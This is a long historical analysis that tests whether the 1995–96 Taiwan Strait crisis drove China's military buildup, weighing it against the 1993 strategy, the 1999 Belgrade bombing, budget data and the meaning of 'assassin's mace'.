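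The last step is to decide how to use the new weapons. A state can choose brinkmanship, escalating quickly and letting events slip partly out of control, or calibrated escalation, raising the pressure one step at a time. Cunningham does not offer a full theory of this choice, but she thinks China's choice depended on its technology, the Communist Party's wish to control its officers, and how badly retaliation in kind would hurt. For example, China's cyber units at first had a good deal of freedom, but its leaders tightened control between 2012 and 2014, when the country had come to depend much more on its own networks.

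Cunningham dates only the missiles to the Taiwan crisis. In her account, China took up cyberattacks as a means of coercion after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and anti-satellite weapons in the early 2000s. The summary of her earlier article, *Strategic Substitution* (2022), begins with the Belgrade bombing and does not mention Taiwan. So even if her theory is entirely right, the 1995–96 crisis explains only one of the three weapons it covers.

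### How she tests it

Much of the evidence comes from Chinese publications that few outsiders had used. They include the PLA's research and teaching texts, which some Chinese bookshops sold until about ten years ago. Cunningham also used a published chronology of the life of Liu Huaqing, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission during the crisis, and biographies of other decision-makers such as Zhu. She interviewed more than 50 Chinese experts. Her dissertation, *Maximizing leverage* (2018), based an earlier form of the theory on a comparison of seven Chinese decisions since 1988 about missiles, cyber operations and space weapons.

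The book traces the history of each weapon from well before the crisis that is supposed to have prompted it, to see whether China could have pursued the weapon sooner. It also compares each weapon with a "shadow case", a different weapon that could have done a similar job but that China did not turn into a tool of coercion.

China's arms industry had developed short-range conventional missiles to sell in the Middle East, but the United States pressed China not to export them. The Second Artillery, the PLA's missile force, then had only nuclear weapons and feared that it would have no part in a small regional war. According to the ChinaTalk interview *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, it asked for the missiles in the late 1980s, largely to ensure its own survival. China could therefore have planned a large conventional missile force years before Lee Teng-hui visited Cornell in 1995. By the same account,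 it did so only after it had fired some of these missiles towards Taiwan, which is good evidence that the available technology does not fully explain the buildup.

### The plan of December 1995

According to Cunningham, China's military leaders judged after the tests of July 1995 that missiles were a good way to deter Taiwan from moving towards independence and to keep the United States out of a conflict. A series of leadership meetings began late that year, and in December the leadership decided to build a larger and more accurate conventional missile force, with longer range, that could threaten both Taiwan and American forces in the region. The DF-15s could already reach Taiwan, so the demand for longer range is the clearest sign that the decision was aimed at American forces too.

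The PLA included the decision in its military plan for 1996 to 2000, the period of China's Ninth Five-Year Plan for the national economy. The military plan called for heavy investment in conventional missiles and gave prominence to shashoujian, or "assassin's mace" weapons, a Chinese expression for a trump card. In January 1996, shortly after the PLA finished the plan, Liu Huaqing acknowledged that the PLA's bombers were backward.

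Cunningham finds Liu's remark useful because bombers could have struck many of the same targets as missiles. Without it, the PLA might seem to have compared every possible weapon and picked the best one for coercion. She concludes that the choice also depended on which technology China had and how easily the party could control it, though neither consideration appeared openly in the deliberations. But the remark explains only why China preferred missiles to bombers, which would have been just as backward without Lee's visit to the United States.

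The evidence that the crisis caused the decision is thinner. She told ChinaTalk that "we can surmise" from the meetings that China's leaders had begun to see what the missile force saw years earlier. For 1999 she can trace each step. Jiang Zemin told the PLA to look for more leverage, Zhang passed on the instruction, small groups studied the options, and their recommendations went back up to Jiang. In the interviews, she describes no comparable sequence of orders for 1995.

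The planning schedule also complicates this case. The Communist Party's Central Committee adopted its proposal for the national plan on 28 September 1995, according to China Daily's *The 9th Five-Year Plan (1996-2000)* (2006), and the old plan ended that December. The PLA would have needed a new plan around then even without a crisis. Lee's visit and the missile tests may have changed its contents, but the date of the decision does not prove that they did. A draft from the spring of 1995, before the visit, would show how much changed.

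It is also unclear whether China's leaders felt short of leverage that December. The year's exercises had drawn little American reaction and seemed to have hurt the KMT at the polls, so China may have ordered more missiles because they appeared to work. It could also have felt short of leverage, since the PLA had little else to use. But if China bought missiles because they seemed to frighten Taiwan, it might have bought many of them even if the United States had been much weaker.

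### Why the plan cannot answer the carriers

The plan could have been a response to the American visa for Lee, or to the first half of the crisis, but not to a deployment that Clinton approved about three months later. The unpublicised passage of *Nimitz* through the strait that December is also unlikely to have prompted the plan, since American officials thought Chinese leaders had not noticed it.

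*The Logic of Strategic Substitution* (Kania 2025), an admiring review of the book, identifies the shock of 1995–96 with the carrier deployment. But the dates in Cunningham's talk rule out the deployment as the trigger for the missile decision, though it may have had an effect later.

The order of events also creates a problem within the theory. Cunningham argues that the crisis convinced China's leaders, who had been unsure, that the United States would intervene in a war over Taiwan. Yet the clearest sign of American intentions was the carrier deployment, which surprised many of them. Gunness and Saunders write that the deployment convinced Chinese leaders to plan for American intervention. If they are right, China chose its missiles before its leaders were fully convinced that the United States would intervene, the belief that made missiles necessary according to the theory.

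China's leaders probably came to expect American intervention by degrees. They already thought it likely in the summer of 1995, and Joseph Nye's noncommittal answer in Beijing that November gave them no reason to relax. They could reasonably have wanted missiles that reached American forces even then. After the carriers arrived, they came close to assuming that the United States would intervene. On this account, the crisis could still explain the missile plan, but the shock behind the plan was milder than people usually think.

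Kania objects more broadly that China was also working on weapons that would take much longer to develop. She doubts that relying on missiles and cyberattacks, expanding the nuclear arsenal and seeking conventional victory were ever mutually exclusive, and thinks China now pursues some mixture of all three. The theory partly allows for this, since Cunningham describes strategic substitution as a successful stopgap while China modernized its conventional forces. But a theory of the stopgap cannot also explain the slower modernization, which made up most of the buildup.

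### What can be tied to the carriers

Gunness and Saunders trace the change in planning to the carriers, which agrees with what Ross heard from Chinese analysts. They also write that the carriers led China to raise its military budgets to pay for an ambitious modernization. The budget increase is harder to interpret, because a rising budget pays for many things and does not show which event persuaded the leadership to approve it.

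A specific purchase is a better test, and the usual example is a pair of Russian *Sovremenny*-class destroyers. Each carried eight Sunburn anti-ship missiles, which have a range of about 100 miles and fly low over the water at two and a half times the speed of sound. Premier Li Peng apparently settled the deal in Moscow in December 1996. The following month, a Jamestown Foundation newsletter item, *Russia Said to Have Sold Two Destroyers to China in Secret Deal*, relayed a Washington Times report and added that the sale "was said to be a direct response" to the carriers.

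The timing of the destroyer purchase fits the popular account better, though China's interest in the ships predated the crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Foreign Conventional Arms Acquisitions*, talks began in 1994, and Russia and China agreed on the sale only in late 1996. Two years of talks had produced no contract before the carriers came, and one followed within nine months. China also paid the whole price of about $1 billion in hard currency, which it had never done before for Russian arms; it had paid for 40 percent of its first Su-27 fighters in barter goods. That suggests China was eager, though Russia may have driven a harder bargain. The carriers' arrival probably helped turn the talks into a contract.

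However, the destroyers were a poor answer to the carriers. They would have had to come within 100 miles of an American carrier to fire their missiles at it, well within range of its aircraft. Arms Control Association's *China Purchases More Russian Destroyers* (2002) reports that the Pentagon thought the ships improved the Chinese navy but did not significantly change the military balance in the strait. The purchase also fits poorly with the theory's emphasis on speed, because China waited more than three years for the first destroyer, which arrived in early 2000, and received the second in January 2001.

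Other purchases that would have been useful against the US Navy came too early to be a response to the events of March 1996. China had agreed by November 1994 to buy four Russian Kilo-class submarines for about $700 million, and two had arrived by the end of 1995. In October 1994 aircraft from the group of the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* tracked a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that this may have strengthened the Chinese navy's resolve to buy quiet Russian submarines quickly. But the negotiations had begun by 1993, so the encounter could only have sped them up.

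The carriers may have affected Chinese military thinking more than any single purchase. The Jamestown Foundation's *China Buys New Russian Destroyers* argues that the deployment focused the PLA on the need to defeat the US Navy, or at least to hold it off long enough to deal with Taiwan. This is plausible, but it is an outside analyst's judgement. Comparing PLA writings on attacking carriers from before and after March 1996 would better test whether the deployment changed the PLA's focus or only made an existing concern more urgent.

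### The GPS story and BeiDou

Another popular story is that the crisis led China to build BeiDou, its satellite navigation system. It goes back to *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, a 2009 article by Chan in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. According to an unnamed retired military official quoted in the article, the PLA fired three missiles into the sea near Keelung in 1996; the first hit its target, but the PLA "lost track of the second and the third". The article attributes this to the United States denying China the use of GPS, the American navigation system, and says the humiliation prompted China to build its own.

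The details do not match the launches. Only one of the March missiles went towards Keelung, and the rest went towards Kaohsiung, at the other end of the island. The missiles the official described were supposed to land 18.5 kilometres from Keelung, about half the distance to the near edge of the danger area. The article also blames the crisis on Lee's "state-to-state" formula, which he did not announce until 1999. Losing track of a missile would not by itself show that anyone had interfered with its guidance, because the missile could still have been on course.

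Later accounts are no better supported. The South China Morning Post's *Was China's military modernisation driven by its humiliation in 1996* says two missiles vanished from the tracking system, but mentions only "suggestions" that the Americans were responsible. The Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou And Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation* reports China's claim that it lost control of one missile. American interference remains possible, but the evidence for it rests on a retired official's memory, reported 13 years later.

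Even if the story is true, it cannot explain why China started BeiDou. Chinese scientists led by Chen Fangyun proposed a navigation system using two satellites in 1983 and demonstrated the idea in orbit in 1989. According to Xinmin Weekly (2020), officials impressed by the American use of GPS in the Gulf War pushed for the project, and China had an overall design by early 1993. The government approved it in early 1994, two years before China fired the missiles. Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2009) gives January as the month of approval, while Zhao's *Navigation system's historical timeline* (2020) gives February.

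An earlier dispute over GPS has a better claim to have influenced BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, than the 1995–96 crisis. In 1993 the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship, was stranded in the Indian Ocean for 24 days, and China accused the United States of jamming its navigation. The South China Morning Post itself later linked BeiDou to this incident, in *After 30 years, China's BeiDou GPS rival*. The incident took place in the summer, after BeiDou's design was ready, so it may have helped the project win approval but did not inspire it.

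The crisis could still have influenced BeiDou's second generation, the system Chan's article was about. The first generation required a user's equipment to send a signal as well as receive one, which is awkward for a missile in flight. The second let users find their position by receiving signals alone. China began to study it in 1999 and formally started construction in 2004, according to the National Academies' *Development of the BeiDou Navigation Satellite System*. A bad experience in 1996 would have been a good argument for building it. But Xinmin Weekly describes an early decision to build a regional system first and a global one later, so China might well have expanded BeiDou anyway. In the Jamestown Foundation's account, which fits the dates better, the trouble in 1996 made Chinese leaders feel they had been right to start the project two years earlier.

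## The case that the buildup had other causes

China had already changed its military strategy in January 1993, two and a half years before it fired missiles towards Taiwan. Fravel (2018), in *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*, attributes the change to the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. If he is right, China would have built much of its modern force even without the Taiwan crisis. Other writers give more weight to the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, or to an economy that could pay for more weapons every year.

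### The strategy of January 1993

The PLA calls its national military strategies "strategic guidelines". Fravel counts nine since 1949 but only three major changes, in 1956, 1980 and 1993, each of which required the PLA to fight, organize and train in a new way. According to many theories, such a change happens after a defeat or when a new threat appears. Neither had happened in 1993, when Chinese leaders considered their regional surroundings the "best ever".

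Fravel argues that militaries trying to catch up learn from other countries' wars. When a war shows that their plans are out of date, they have a strong reason to change them, even if nobody is threatening them. He adds that China's military can make such changes only when the Communist Party's leaders are united, because they then leave military planning to the generals instead of drawing them into politics.

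The Gulf War gave the PLA a reason to change. Since 1988 it had been preparing for "local wars", meaning limited conflicts near China's borders, but it had not worked out how to fight them. In early March 1991, days after the fighting in the Gulf ended, the Central Military Commission ordered an army-wide study of the war. *China's Post-Cold War Challenges and the Birth of its Current Military Strategy* (Lai, 2016) reports that Chinese air defence specialists noticed that jamming, cruise missiles and stealth aircraft had disabled Iraq's command system as soon as the war began, so the Iraqis could not organize a national defence. Iraq's air defences used Soviet technology from the 1960s and 1970s, and much of the PLA's equipment was even older. In June Jiang Zemin admitted that China lagged "far behind" in weapons and that some of the gaps were growing. He wanted offensive weapons, while the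 specialists had mostly asked for better defences.

The new strategy still took almost two years. After the PLA killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the party's leaders split over economic reform, and the army turned to running loyalty campaigns and investigating its own officers. The General Staff Department, which ran the PLA's operations, suggested in 1991 that the PLA review its strategy, and submitted another report in January 1992. Neither led to a new strategy until Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, had won the argument over reform and removed the general who controlled military appointments. The PLA then moved quickly. A new Central Military Commission took office in October 1992, senior officers met to discuss strategy on 4 and 5 December, and Jiang announced the new guideline on 13 January 1993.

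This timing supports Fravel, since the PLA had its reason to change in March 1991 but acted only after the party had settled its quarrel. The later record does too. If the Taiwan crisis had transformed Chinese strategy, a new guideline should have followed in 1996 or 1997, but the next one came in June 2004. Fravel classes it as a minor adjustment and links it to the wars in Kosovo and Iraq.

### How the guideline changed the PLA

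The 1993 guideline required the PLA to prepare for "winning local wars under modern especially high-technology conditions". Liu Huaqing, the vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission who oversaw equipment, later explained that the PLA had planned to wear down an invader in long defensive battles deep inside China, mainly on land. Under the new guideline, he said, it would prepare for short, decisive campaigns along the coast and borders, in which the navy and air force would do much more of the fighting.

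That change made different weapons useful. At the December 1992 meeting Zhang Wannian, then chief of the general staff, asked for "fists" and "assassin's maces". The fists were to be mobile units, especially naval, air and conventional missile forces, that could reach a trouble spot quickly and take control of it. The assassin's maces were to be a few carefully chosen advanced weapons. Both conventional missiles and assassin's maces reappeared in the military plan of December 1995, which Cunningham traces to the Taiwan crisis, so the crisis cannot have introduced either idea. Zhang's remarks come from books that the PLA's press published in 2008 and 2011, and its editors may have chosen the passages that looked best in hindsight. As far as these books show, Zhang did not propose a missile force in 1992 on the scale that China later built.

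Fravel lists the reforms that put the guideline into effect. The General Staff Department issued a new training programme for the whole army in December 1995, the same month the leadership decided to expand the missile force. New rules for joint operations between the services followed in January 1999. Two rounds of cuts, in 1997 and 2003, removed 700,000 soldiers, and the ground forces shrank by 19 percent while the navy and air force shrank by 11 percent each. The December 1995 plan therefore came when reform was already under way.

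The guideline's effect on foreign purchases is harder to isolate. Grinter, in *The Dragon Awakes*, summarizes a colleague's finding that the Gulf War prompted the PLA to begin serious weapons imports, chiefly from Russia, western Europe and Israel. But China bought its first Su-27 fighters in 1992, before the guideline existed, and Lai traces that purchase to 1989. The United States had been helping China improve the electronics of its best fighter and suspended the work in protest at the Tiananmen killings. The Soviet Union was willing to sell China its latest aircraft instead, and Liu sent a delegation to investigate. The Gulf War then gave him a strong argument for spending the money. The negotiations for Kilo submarines and *Sovremenny* destroyers, under way by 1993 and 1994, fit the new strategy well, but Russia was also one of the few sellers available to China.

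Some of China's naval ambitions predated the crisis. In 1975 Liu proposed that China build a 40,000-ton aircraft carrier and have it in service by 1990. The events of 1996 may have helped his case.

### Whether Taiwan was already the target

Fravel and Lai use many of the same memoirs and speeches but disagree about what these sources show. Fravel thinks a change in warfare led the PLA to adopt a new strategy when China faced no pressing threat. Lai thinks the strategy was a response to the threat that Taiwan might become legally independent with American support. In the January 1993 speech, Jiang did say that the PLA's main task was to prevent a major incident of "Taiwan independence".

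Lai's account begins in March 1990, when Liu started work on a ten-year plan for the PLA. According to Liu's memoir, Taiwan had become a prominent problem because China could no longer balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union did not collapse until December 1991, so the memoir, published in 2004, may partly reflect hindsight. Lai also lists the American sale of F-16s to Taiwan in 1992 among the events that gave the new strategy momentum. That sale came more than a year after the Central Military Commission ordered its study of the Gulf War, so it could have sharpened the strategy but not started it.

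The two accounts are compatible if the Gulf War shaped how the PLA expected to fight a war over Taiwan. On either account, Taiwan was the PLA's main concern more than two years before Lee Teng-hui visited Cornell. The United States' role in the strategy is less certain. General Zhang Zhen, who led the drafting, thought only that future regional wars might involve the Americans. Zhang Wannian named no opponent in the remarks Lai quotes, but Lai concludes that he meant Taiwan and "its American patron".

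### The accidental missile force

Neither theory fully explains the conventional missiles that China fired in 1995 and 1996. According to Cunningham, the missile force got them because American pressure had blocked their export and because the force wanted a role in local wars. The government had told the arms industry to earn its own money when defence budgets were tight, and for a while the industry did well. Grinter puts Chinese arms sales at about $2 billion a year at their height in the mid-1990s.

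Cunningham told ChinaTalk that the force made its request when China's leaders called in the force's commanders and asked what role they would play in a local war. This was before the Gulf War and well before the Taiwan crisis, so neither event can explain the request.

The accident explains why China had such missiles in 1995, but not why it went on to build so many. A branch that asks for a new weapon usually gets a modest number. China's leaders had to decide that missiles deserved a large share of a small budget, and the only dated decision to do so came in December 1995. The buildup probably required both the missile force's lobbying and the crisis. Without the lobbying, China would have had nothing suitable to fire in July 1995 and no experience of what the missiles could do.

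### The bombing of the Belgrade embassy

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said it had chosen the target by mistake. Chinese leaders had spent eight years studying how accurately American forces could strike, and they did not believe the bombing was an accident. Kania writes in The Strategy Bridge's *Not a “New Era”* that the bombs reportedly destroyed only the part of the building that the defence attaché and intelligence officers used. She considers this a coincidence and does not find the claim of a deliberate attack credible, but she thinks the detail hardened Chinese suspicions.

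The war itself also alarmed Beijing. NATO had intervened in an ethnic conflict inside another country without approval from the United Nations Security Council, where China has a veto. Chinese military writers warned that the same reasoning could justify intervention practically anywhere, according to *Operation Allied Force*, a survey of their views of the campaign. Kania names the western region of Xinjiang as one place where Chinese leaders feared this could happen.

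China's military response is better documented than its response to the Taiwan crisis. The Central Military Commission decided at an emergency meeting to "accelerate" the development of assassin's mace weapons. According to Zhang Wannian's biography, which Kania quotes from other scholars' work, Jiang told the PLA to develop "whatever the enemy is most fearful of". This began the search for leverage that Cunningham traces from Jiang down to the PLA's study groups. Fu Quanyou, by then chief of the general staff, told officers to find a way for the weaker side to win, and the study groups looked for one in the Kosovo war.

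The groups concluded that the large missile force China already planned would not be enough. Cyberattacks looked promising, partly because Serbian hackers had defaced NATO web pages during the war, and the PLA noticed how quickly and cheaply they had caused trouble for a far stronger opponent. Chinese officers had known about "computer virus weapons" since the Gulf War, but Cunningham finds that the PLA began to pursue them for coercion only after the bombing.

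China took longer to pursue anti-satellite weapons. Cunningham infers from Jiang's speeches that it decided to do so between late 2000 and late 2002, at least a year and a half after the bombing. Another crisis occurred in that period, when an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan in April 2001. China used a laser to dazzle an American satellite around 2005, and in 2007 it destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. Some of the underlying research began much earlier. The government's 863 Program, begun in 1986 in response to American plans for missile defence, included work on lasers, space and missiles, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PLA’s High-Tech Future*. But Cunningham says that after the Gulf War the PLA mainly wanted satellites of its own, and that it began to think about attacking other countries'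 satellites only in the late 1990s.

Kania links the bombing to a much longer list of weapons. The PLA started a secret "New-Type High-Technology Weapons Plan", also called the 995 Plan after the year and month of the bombing. She reports that the plan covered new drones and the DF-21D, a ballistic missile meant to hit aircraft carriers, and that its priorities appear to have included advanced fighters, stealthy long-range bombers and electronic countermeasures.

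The evidence for the plan is stronger than the evidence for the list of its projects. China has never disclosed the projects, and the claim about the DF-21D and the drones goes back to a 2012 talk by a Chinese speaker, Yao Youzhi, which is no longer online. A programme with such a broad remit might also have absorbed weapons that engineers were already working on, as the word "accelerate" suggests.

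China's response to the Belgrade bombing was also partly connected to the Taiwan crisis. In 1999 the PLA was looking for ways to make American involvement in a future conflict too dangerous, above all in the Taiwan Strait. By then China's leaders almost took it for granted that the United States would intervene there, a belief that dated from March 1996. The bombing convinced them that American intentions were hostile and that their existing plans were too weak, but they were still planning for the same war.

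### What China could afford

Jiang argued in 1991 that military strength depends on national wealth, and the 1993 guideline put economic development first. China then grew richer quickly. It would probably have bought better weapons whatever the United States did, so its rising defence budget is not by itself evidence that it was reacting to a crisis.

Official Chinese figures show no jump in defence spending after March 1996. The published budget was 63.7 billion yuan in 1995, 72.0 billion in 1996 and 81.3 billion in 1997. It grew about 16 percent in 1995 and about 13 percent in each of the next two years. The monograph *The PLA and the Kosovo Conflict* likewise describes increases of 12 to 13 percent a year over a decade. The published budget was already rising at that pace before the carriers arrived, although Gunness and Saunders link the carriers to higher military budgets.

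The case for the Belgrade bombing as a cause has the same problem. The South China Morning Post's *How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a ‘wake-up’ call* (2024) dates the start of more than a decade of double-digit increases in military spending to 1999, and it quotes a researcher who credits the bombing with a "significant role". But double-digit increases had begun long before then. Official spending grew by about 12 percent in 2000, the first full budget year after the bombing, which was a smaller increase than in 1999. The increase of about 19 percent in 2001 could be a delayed response, but it could equally reflect pay rises or other costs.

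Chinese consumer prices rose by about 24 percent in 1994 and 17 percent in 1995, so the PLA's large budget increases in those years added little or nothing to what it could buy. By 1998 prices were falling slightly, and an increase of the same size bought a good deal more. The PLA's purchasing power therefore grew much faster after the crisis than before it, but mostly because inflation had ended. Defence took only a little more than 1 percent of national output in both 1995 and 2000, which suggests that economic growth paid for most of the increase.

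All of this depends on published budgets, which left out many military expenses. *The PLA and the Kosovo Conflict* gives a common estimate that China actually spent three to four times the official amount. If the government paid for secret weapons outside the budget, it could have reacted strongly to either crisis without the spending appearing in these numbers. The totals can rule out a large change in the official budget after 1996, but not a change in what the money bought.

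### When the major programmes began

The start dates of individual weapons programmes are a better test than the totals. In the table, a programme begins when China first tried to obtain the weapon or decided to develop it for military use. General research does not count, because including it would date almost every programme to the 1980s.

| Programme | First known step | Later steps | When it began |
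|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range conventional missiles | Missile force asks for them in the late 1980s | Fired near Taiwan in July 1995; leadership decides on a larger force in December 1995 | Before 1995, with a major expansion in 1995–96 |
| Kilo submarines | Talks with Russia by 1993 | Agreement by November 1994; two delivered by the end of 1995 | Before 1995 |
| *Sovremenny* destroyers | Talks with Russia in 1994 | Sale agreed in late 1996; deliveries in 2000 and 2001 | Before 1995, with the contract in 1995–96 |
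| Anti-ship ballistic missile (DF-21D) | Disputed: 1996 or after May 1999 | Shown at a parade in 2015 | Uncertain |
| Cyber weapons for coercion | PLA studies of the Kosovo war in 1999 | Tighter central control from 2012 to 2014 | After May 1999 |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Decision between late 2000 and late 2002 | Satellite destroyed in 2007 | After May 1999 |

None of the six programmes is known to have begun in 1995–96. China made two large decisions in those years, to expand its missile force and to sign the deal for the destroyers, but both involved weapons it already had or was already trying to buy. If the carriers had started the buildup, more of the programmes should have begun in the three years after March 1996.

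The anti-ship ballistic missile could be the exception, and it matters most because it is the weapon most obviously aimed at carriers. Kania gives it two origins in the same article. Citing a chronology of Liu Huaqing's life, she says that the decision to develop "carrier killer" missiles can partly be traced to the 1996 crisis, but she also lists the DF-21D among the reported results of the 995 Plan. Both may be true if China took up the idea after the US sent carriers and funded it properly only after Belgrade. Lai writes that the assassin's maces of the 1993 strategy "turned out to be" this missile and fast anti-ship cruise missiles, but that describes the eventual result and isn't evidence that anyone was designing an anti-ship ballistic missile in 1992.

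Some of the dates are also more reliable than others. Foreign governments and journalists could follow the submarine and destroyer deals as they happened. The dates for weapons China developed itself come largely from official biographies and speeches, which tend to present decisions as responses to dramatic events. A quiet approval in 1997 or 1998 would be easy to miss, so the evidence may overstate how much was decided in May 1999.

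### What the crisis changed

China had set the direction of its military modernization before the crisis. By 1993 the PLA was already moving from a large land army towards ships, aircraft and missiles for short wars near the coast, chiefly with Taiwan in mind. Cunningham largely accepts this. She told ChinaTalk that the 1993 strategy came from watching American operations rather than from a direct American threat, and she recommends Fravel, her doctoral adviser, on the subject. Their theories mostly explain different things. Fravel explains China's long effort to become able to fight modern wars, and Cunningham explains the weapons it added because that effort would take too long.

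The crisis had a larger effect on whom the PLA prepared to fight. Before it, the PLA was preparing for a war over Taiwan without knowing whether the United States would take part. Afterwards, it planned on the assumption that American intervention was close to certain. The crisis also seems to have changed the size of the missile force, though the evidence for this is the timing of the December 1995 decision and Cunningham's reading of the meetings that led to it. The main evidence of urgency in 1996 is the destroyer contract. The evidence for 1999 is much more direct, because Jiang ordered the PLA to speed up that year and it produced new plans in response.

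Without the Taiwan crisis, China would almost certainly still have bought Russian submarines and fighters, cut its ground forces and kept some conventional missiles, because it had begun doing all of this before Lee's visit. Its missile force would probably have been smaller in the late 1990s, but it is much harder to say whether that difference would have lasted. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official who took part in the ChinaTalk interview, thinks some other incident would have set off a similar buildup, given China's growing wealth and repeated American displays of military strength. Such an incident soon occurred with the Belgrade bombing. But Chinese leaders interpreted the bombing with the 1996 crisis in mind, and without that memory they might have been angry at the United States without concluding that they needed new ways to keep it out of a war over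 Taiwan. Cunningham thinks that if China had avoided all the crises of the period, it might have modernized its conventional forces without investing in missiles, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons as tools of pressure.

Without the carriers, the crisis would probably have made even less difference to the buildup. China would still have had the missile plan of December 1995, the submarines and the talks about destroyers. It might have signed for the destroyers later or not at all, and it would have been less sure that the United States would fight. The main doubt concerns the anti-ship ballistic missile. If records from 1996 showed that China decided to develop it because of *Independence* and *Nimitz*, the popular account would be right about at least China's best-known weapon.

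## The search for "assassin's mace" weapons

China's military leaders called for "assassin's mace" weapons, or *shashoujian*, in 1992, 1995 and 1999. Some American analysts think the word names a military doctrine, perhaps backed by a secret weapons programme. Others think it is an everyday expression that Chinese generals happened to like. The disagreement affects how well analysts can use the buildup to predict China's behaviour. If China is following a doctrine rooted in its traditions, it might meet any stronger opponent in the same way, but analysts could predict very little from the generals' use of a popular phrase.

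### What the word means

The three characters of *shashoujian* mean "kill", "hand" and a sword, club or mace. *Shashou* on its own means a hired killer, hence the usual English translation, "assassin's mace". Grouping the last two characters instead gives "killing hand mace". *Demystifying Shashoujian*, a 2004 study by Bruzdzinski, describes the hand mace as a real weapon about 15 to 20 inches long. A fighter could hide it in a wide sleeve, and a forged one could break a sword or crush a skull through a helmet.

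Bruzdzinski also retells a legend about a general of the Tang dynasty (618–907) who taught his cousin to fight with a similar weapon. The general kept back his best move, the *shashoujian*, because he feared his cousin would surpass him. In this story the word means a technique that is valuable partly because nobody else knows it.

People now use the word much more loosely. According to a 2009 Wired article quoted on Wikipedia, sports commentators, businessmen and even romantic advice columnists use it.

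### How the PLA took it up

Bruzdzinski thinks the PLA began using the term "assassin's mace" in about 1955, when China started the programme that produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite. His evidence is a group of articles from 1997 onwards that compare assassin's maces with that programme. The articles show how later writers saw the programme, but not what anyone called it in the 1950s.

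The more reliably dated uses of the term begin after the Gulf War. In June 1991 Jiang Zemin told a seminar that China had to develop its own assassin's maces to stand any chance against a powerful opponent, according to the South China Morning Post's *When China's military lagged behind US, it pursued an 'assassin's mace' tactic*. Zhang Wannian made his request in December 1992.

The first detailed public call for "assassin's mace" weapons came from Captain Shen Zhongchang and two colleagues at the Chinese navy's research institute. *China's Military Strategy Toward the U.S.* (Pillsbury 2001) describes two articles in the journal *China Military Science* in which they argued that a weaker navy could strike ships with land-based missiles and aircraft, and attack the satellites and supply lines that a stronger navy relied on. Pillsbury dates the first article to late 1995, but his footnote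 cites the journal's first issue of that year, which Bruzdzinski dates to 20 February. That was three months before Clinton approved Lee Teng-hui's visa, so the term was already in print when the Taiwan crisis began.

More senior officers then began using the term. In March 1997 the president of the Academy of Military Science, the commanders of two military regions and the commander of the navy all called for assassin's maces in a single issue of the same journal. Four senior officers are unlikely to have chosen the same expression by chance, so it had probably become an approved slogan by then.

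Pillsbury, a China specialist who worked with the Pentagon, attributes the idea to officers who believed that information technology was transforming war and wanted China to leap ahead of the United States. He says that a rival school that favoured gradual preparation for local wars never asked for such weapons, and that no senior leader endorsed them until the late 1990s. Evidence that emerged later contradicts both claims. Zhang asked for assassin's maces while he was chief of the general staff and was helping to prepare the local-war strategy of 1993.

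### The case for a doctrine

Pillsbury links the weapons to a body of Chinese military thought called "the inferior defeats the superior". In his account, the weaker side studies its opponent for vital weak points, lulls it into complacency and then strikes at the right moment with an unexpected weapon. He says his interviews in China suggested that some of these ideas were highly classified. Bruzdzinski reports that when Pillsbury asked a senior PLA strategist about *shashoujian*, the strategist said it could not be discussed.

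Bruzdzinski goes further and treats the term as part of China's "strategic culture". He argues that it appealed to officers of every school of thought because it linked new technology to an old tradition. He also thinks that by 2000 there were signs of a secret programme.

Bruzdzinski points out that the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), a US government service that translated foreign publications, had rendered *shashoujian* in at least 15 ways since 1996, including "magic weapon", "silver bullets", "new type weapons" and "vital acupuncture point weapons". An American searching for one translation would have missed most of the others. When Bruzdzinski left the word in Chinese wherever it appeared, he saw a pattern that made him think it was more than an idiom.

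The method finds scattered uses of the term but cannot show that they share a technical meaning. An English idiom such as "silver bullet" would look like a code word if a foreign analyst left it untranslated in every American defence article. The FBIS translators may have varied their wording because Chinese authors meant different things.

Pillsbury reproduces a 14-entry list of weapons by Thomas Torda, a former FBIS translator. Chinese sources had called only the first six entries assassin's maces. The other eight, including killer satellites, a fast torpedo and supersonic anti-ship missiles, were "killer" weapons or super-weapons. One of the six, the low-momentum rocket propulsion used on the first flight of the Shenzhou spacecraft, is not a weapon.

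Pillsbury's chronology also records that in 2001 Chinese military publications applied the word to a Russian nuclear missile, American Tomahawk cruise missiles and two American airborne divisions. The American examples could hardly have been part of a secret Chinese doctrine for weak states, so the word must often have meant simply a very effective weapon or force.

Yang Zhibo, a senior colonel at the air force's command college, gave the fullest Chinese definition in 2002. He wrote in the air force newspaper that an assassin's mace was basically "whatever the PLA needs to win future local wars", whether equipment or a way of fighting. This is broad enough to cover almost any useful reform, which supports reading the term as an idiom. But Yang also wrote that China would have to complete a development programme that served all the services and produced more than "one or two advanced weapons".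 China could use foreign technology, he wrote, but should not buy the whole system abroad, because the enemy would know how it worked and the seller might cut off supplies in a war. The Russian destroyers and submarines would not have met that standard.

### Johnston's reply

In an August 2002 paper, the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston challenged the mystique around the term. *Shashoujian* (2013), a China-US Focus article by the history student Mark Gabrielson, summarizes his findings. Johnston counted how often the term appeared and found it "virtually undetectable" in Chinese military and political language before 1999, although writers on economics already used it widely and it was common in popular culture. Gabrielson does not give the counts, but he thanks Johnston for commenting on drafts, so the summary is probably faithful.

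Johnston's result is consistent with Pillsbury's finding of more than 20 articles that used the word, because a couple of dozen articles over several years would be a tiny share of a literature as large as the PLA's. Pillsbury showed that important officers used the word even though, as Johnston found, Chinese military writers in general did not.

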